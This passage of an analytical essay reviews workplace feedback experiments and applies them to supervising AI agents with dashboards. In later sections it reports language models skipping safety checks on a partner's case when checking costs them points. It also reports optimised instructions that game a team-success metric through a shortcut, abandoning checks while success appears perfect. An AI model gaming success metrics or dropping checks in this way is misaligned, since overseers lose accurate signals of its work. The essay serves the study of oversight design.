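Nonproductive time fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the other centres, which is 11% of its previous average, or about 16 minutes in an eight-hour day. Productive time rose by 2.7 points and support time by 0.7, but neither change was statistically significant. Bernstein and Li conclude that mechanics tried to avoid looking bad more than they tried to excel. The time data alone only weakly support this. The three shares must add up to the whole day, and the estimates put most of the saved time into productive work, though they are too imprecise to confirm it. Better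 evidence comes from a research assistant who worked alongside the mechanics for a week. One mechanic told him that the goal was to "conform, not excel".

The study also measured whether mechanics opened the scorecard, which many studies leave out. Mechanics received a link every morning, and the average mechanic opened the scorecard at least once every three days. Centres where mechanics opened it more often improved more, but four centres are too few to show that opening it caused the improvement.

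Mechanics reduced their nonproductive time more if they felt poorly supported by their supervisors, had little interest in the work itself, or cared more about outside rewards. These comparisons rely on a survey that only 51% of the mechanics answered.

The company also recorded customer ratings and whether mechanics solved the problem on the first visit. These are the closest figures to a measure of mistakes. Neither changed significantly during the study, so they provide no evidence that the scorecard made repairs better or worse.

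Selling snacks on trains is easier to measure than repairing gas appliances. *Go beyond (your) average* (2019), a working paper by Steffen and von Bieberstein, reports an experiment with 164 minibar stewards on Swiss trains, who saw different messages on their electronic tills for four months. The stewards already earned bonuses, worth up to 20% of their monthly income, for outselling colleagues on the same shifts. The experiment added recent sales averages for the shift they were working.

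| Message on the till | Hourly revenue compared with a thank-you message |
|---|---|
| Steward's own average | +1.7% (not significant) |
| All stewards' average | +3.3% |
| Both averages | +3.9% |

The differences between the three messages were not significant, so the study does not show that people need to know how others are doing. The gains also appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the stewards' earlier performance and for features of the shift, such as its starting city. Some adjustment is reasonable because revenue varies so much between routes. But Steffen and von Bieberstein also had to leave out about a third of the shifts in the two groups that saw a personal average, mostly because the steward had not worked the same shift recently. They left out only 2% in the group that saw just the general average, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

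Stewards who normally sold slightly less than average accounted for most of the gain, while the best and worst sellers showed no significant response. The extra revenue came mainly from serving more customers, as one would expect if stewards simply worked harder.

The paper also cites experiments in which feedback did harm. At a furniture company, salespeople who saw their own rank every day sold less. In another workplace, daily charts of each team's productivity led people to leave more of the work to their teammates, and overall performance fell when no money depended on the ranking. In another study, professionals achieved the highest customer satisfaction when they received detailed information only once a month, apparently because people give too much weight to the latest figures. Someone who watches an agent's success rate change every few minutes could easily make the same mistake.

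### Learning that a partner has checked

Employees often know that someone could check their work but not whether anyone has. *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2021) tested whether finding out makes a difference. In the experiment, 176 participants played 15 rounds of a game in pairs. Each player chose high or low effort, and the second player could look at the first player's choice before deciding. Both earned £8 if both chose high effort and £2 if both chose low effort. If only one chose high effort, that player earned nothing and the other earned £10.

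In some pairs, the first player learned after each round whether the second player had looked, while in others the first player never found out. The researchers also ran both versions in which a computer randomly decided whether the second player saw the choice.

| Who decided whether to look | First player found out | First player did not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Second player | 74% high effort | 62% high effort |
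| Computer | 69% high effort | 50% high effort |

Combining the rows gives 72% against 58%, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Neither row is significant by itself. In a more detailed statistical model, both players were 16 percentage points more likely to choose high effort when the first player found out (p = 0.014).

Drouvelis and colleagues think that choosing to look reveals what kind of partner someone is. People who plan to answer high effort with high effort have a reason to look, so the first player can trust them more. First players were indeed about 18 percentage points more likely to choose high effort after their partner had chosen to look, with no similar difference when a computer decided. But this explanation can only be partial, because finding out the first player's effort made at least as much difference in pairs where the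 computer decided at random, which reveals nothing about the partner.

Second players looked about equally often whether or not their partner would find out (79% and 83% of the time), so being open about checks didn't discourage people from making them. But looking always revealed the partner's choice perfectly, so the experiment didn't test how well people recognise a mistake.

### Solving a murder together

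Goyal and Fussell (2016), in *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis*, came closest to testing whether a shared display helps people avoid a wrong conclusion. Twenty pairs of students played detectives in separate cubicles. Each pair had about 20 documents between them, covering seven murders and about 40 possible suspects. They had 50 minutes to share clues and identify a serial killer.

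Half of the pairs had a chat window and shared digital notes. The other half also had a window for hypotheses, with separate spaces for evidence for and against each one, and a row of small figures representing suspects. A suspect's figure darkened each time either partner mentioned that person. Unnamed figures beside the named ones reminded the pair that they might not have considered every suspect.

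With the additional displays, 75% of participants named the right killer, compared with 30% without them. Participants with the displays also recalled more clues (4.3 against 2.9), though this difference was borderline. The reported p-value for naming the killer is 0.004, but the test seems to count 40 separate people, although partners worked out the answer together. If each pair counts once, about seven or eight of ten pairs with the displays were right, against three of ten without them. An exact test then gives a p-value of 0.18 for seven pairs or 0.07 for eight, so the result is promising but much less certain than reported.

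A correct answer also doesn't show that one partner corrected the other. Participants often used the hypothesis window to record conclusions they had already reached, and some avoided adding evidence against a partner's idea. One said she didn't know enough about her partner's cases to add any. Goyal and Fussell cite earlier research in which analysts treated information from a partner as valid regardless of its quality.

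The suspect figures may have helped in a different way. Several participants used them to check that they weren't concentrating on one person or case. The display drew attention to what the pair had neglected, much as a line reading "No test includes a refund" would for an agent's code. The experiment tested both additions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Participants nevertheless rated the fuller interface less useful, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 3.68 for the simpler one. They had more things to watch, and some called the figures a distraction. A company that chose between the two by asking its staff would have picked the simpler interface, even though most people who used it failed to identify the killer.

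### From more effort to fewer errors

Activity displays do help human teams in some cases, but mostly because people work harder or cooperate more. The argument about AI agents concludes that displays help catch errors, which is a different kind of help. That conclusion would not follow from the results in human teams even if agents were exactly like human colleagues.

An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a worker makes errors in 10% of their jobs and a supervisor catches 40% of the errors. The share of jobs that are still wrong afterwards is

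10% × (1 − 0.4) = 6%

A display that makes the worker more careful might lower the error rate from 10% to 8%. If the supervisor still catches 40% of errors, 4.8% of jobs are still wrong, so the customer benefits although the supervisor is no better at finding errors. If the display doesn't affect the worker, the supervisor would have to catch 52% of errors to achieve the same result. A dashboard can reduce the number of errors an AI agent makes only if the agent behaves differently because of it.

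In the experiments with students, mechanics and stewards, the people whose activity was displayed also saw the display, so they could compare themselves with others and feel embarrassed or encouraged. An agent dashboard normally shows the agent's activity to someone else. Unless the agent learns of the dashboard through its instructions, tools or training, it cannot react to it.

### Free-riding among language models

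Lijo's AI reviewer was already some evidence that agents sometimes respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Moral hazard is the economists' term for people doing too little because others can't see their effort or because others get most of its benefit. A common form in teams is free-riding, which means leaving the work to others while sharing in the result.

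Malenfant had language models play a game in which each agent must choose an option for its own case. One option is unsafe, but only another agent can find out which. That agent can either earn a small reward by answering an easy question of its own, or give up the reward and pay to check its partner's case. If it checks, it can post a warning that helps the partner choose safely.

In one version, a fixed script controlled the partner, and a check always led to success for the team. The easy question was worth 0.35 points, and success was worth 1 point to the two agents together. If α is the share of that point that goes to the agent doing the check, and k is the cost of checking, then

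agent's gain from checking = α − 0.35 − k

With k at 0.10, checking benefits the agent only if it receives more than 45% of the point. Checking benefits the pair however the point is split, because it produces 1 point and uses up 0.45.

Three models switched between checking and not checking close to the predicted break-even point across nine different point deductions. The table shows how often they checked when checking would lose them 0.05 points, make no difference to their score, or gain them 0.05 points.

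| Model | Small loss | Break-even | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | over 99% |

A human team would probably not respond this precisely. But other models behaved differently. Fable 5 checked in 98% of decisions where checking would lose it points, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Opus also checked in 46% of such decisions overall, although it mostly declined when the loss was small.

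The same model can also change its behaviour when the set-up changes. In the full game, where the partner was another model rather than a script, Fable checked 56% of the time when checking was free, 6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol checked 99% of the time at 0.15 and 4% at 0.40. So it would be unwise to call one model cooperative and another selfish based on a single game.

These results concern incentives stated in the models' instructions. Warnings in the main experiments were anonymous, so those experiments don't show whether agents check more when others can see that they checked. An ordinary activity dashboard also doesn't offer agents points. The experiments show that agents can respond to incentives, but they don't show that a dashboard would be an incentive.

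Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, acknowledge that it is less clear how agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that agents' responses depend on training. They still recommend treating agents as if they maximised money, partly because the companies that sell agents maximise money. Their example is a decline in the quality of Claude Code's work on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed it to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to a middle level. This is better evidence about the provider than about the agent, because people at Anthropic chose those settings.

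The provider may therefore be the party that a customer's display can influence. A provider that charges per token earns more when its agents are long-winded, while one that charges a fixed subscription saves money by giving customers less computing. A display that shows how much an agent did and how good the result was makes it easier for customers to complain or to pay by results.

### When success hides the missing checks

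Malenfant also had an automatic method repeatedly rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate across games rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which the model checked its partner's case when it had the opportunity fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The model had found a shortcut. Each option had a visible value, and during this training the unsafe option always had the highest value. The rewritten instructions told the agents to take the option with the second-highest value, so they no longer needed to check. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, success fell to zero. With its original instructions, the same model had succeeded in 89% and 100% of games under those two conditions, respectively.

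A dashboard that charted only team success would have shown steady improvement until the conditions changed. A chart of how often agents checked one another's cases would have revealed the problem early, but only to a supervisor who knew that the checks mattered. This is a better argument for activity displays than any from the research on effort, because it doesn't depend on agents minding being watched. The chart has to show the right activity, though, since a count of messages or completed games would not have revealed the problem.

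### Colleagues who share the same blind spots

The shortcut also illustrates another difference from human teams. The researcher ran the rewriting three times for Muse, and all three runs arrived at the same rule and failed. Human colleagues can share a misconception too, especially if they trained in the same place, but they usually differ in experience and in what they notice.

This matters when one team member checks another's work. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is

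m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if these are unrelated to 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. With m at 60%:

| Correlation | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 60% |

At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. The correlation between copies of one model with similar instructions is probably between 0 and 1, and the three Muse runs suggest that it can come close to 1. A display could at least show which model and which source material each reviewer used. A supervisor could then discount agreement between near-identical agents and give more weight to a check by a different model or a person.

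Agents also produce far more work than human colleagues. The average student team in the experiment with the coloured bar made 1,468 keystrokes during the test. At the speeds that Long and colleagues cite for coding agents, and assuming four characters per token, one agent writes that much in eight to eleven seconds. An agent's share of the typing doesn't show how hard it is trying. A member of a human team can read most of what three colleagues write and notice something odd without looking for it, but a supervisor with three busy agents can't.

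People in a team often know more about each other than the display shows. Everyone who had the coloured bar knew that the others could see it too, and such common knowledge lets people adjust without saying anything. A student whose part of the bar is narrow, for example, can guess what the others are thinking. Agents that work from separate instructions may not know what the supervisor has seen or approved, or even that another agent exists, and showing information on the supervisor's screen doesn't pass it on to the agents.

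Colleagues can also explain themselves. The gas mechanics still talked to their supervisors every day, and one valued having a supervisor who knew what the job was like, which the figures did not show. A supervisor can ask a mechanic why a repair took two hours and learn that the customer's boiler was behind a locked door. An agent will also answer such a question, and its answer may help, but if its log is wrong, as it was for the pizza order, its explanation may rest on the same mistake.

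### Coordination carries over

Displays can help people coordinate agents for much the same reasons that they help human teams, because this benefit doesn't depend on how the workers feel about being watched. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use Malone and Crowston's 1990 theory of coordination, which distinguishes three kinds of dependency between activities, all of which occur among agents. One activity may need the output of another, as when an agent waits for a specification. Several may need the same resource, as when two agents need to change the same file. Or two may have to happen at related times, as when a test has to start as soon as a server is running.

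A supervisor who sees these connections can change the order of the work or keep two agents apart, as users of ParallelPilot did. Money is also a shared resource. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget, and agents that discussed endlessly with one another. A running total of spending, shown beside a limit, would make both problems obvious to someone with no technical knowledge, but most silent defects are harder to display.

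However, good coordination can make oversight harder. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an economic model in which AI does several neighbouring steps and a person checks only the last one. Each step added to the chain saves the person a check. This works well if the final result reveals any earlier mistake, but a billing report built on a wrong specification wouldn't reveal the error. A display that helps a manager build longer chains should therefore also show where a person last checked the work.

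The team experiments also suggest that a figure needs a fair comparison. The till showed stewards the average for the same shift, because sales on a busy route are a poor guide to sales on a quiet one. A supervisor can't tell much from "412 tool calls" without knowing whether similar tasks normally take 40 or 4,000. A typical range for the same kind of task would help them spot an unusual run, though an agent can also make mistakes in a normal number of steps.

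### Who benefits from the display

The average effect of a display can hide large differences between people. The coloured bar helped teams with few conscientious members, and the sales messages mainly affected stewards just below the average. Agent dashboards could easily help some supervisors more than others too. Suppose half of a company's supervisors are careful and catch 60% of errors with or without a dashboard, while the other half catch 20% without it and 40% with it. The dashboard raises the company's average from 40% to 50%. But if the company tries it on volunteers first, and mostly careful people volunteer, it will conclude that the dashboard doesn't help.

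The opposite is also possible. If only people who control their attention well benefit, as in *The benefits of automation transparency*, the supervisors who most need help might gain least from a detailed trace. A display that motivates people and one that gives them more to read may well suit different supervisors. Experiments would need to measure how carefully supervisors check before they get the dashboard, then compare how much the careful and less careful ones improve.

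Supervisors also work in teams, so the research on social loafing applies more directly to them than to their agents. When five people share responsibility for a group of agents, showing who has reviewed what would probably get the least active reviewers to do more, as the coloured bar did with the least active students. But if the display counted opened traces, reviewers could raise their counts without reading anything, just as the students could type anything. Showing how well each reviewer distinguishes planted errors from correct runs would avoid this.
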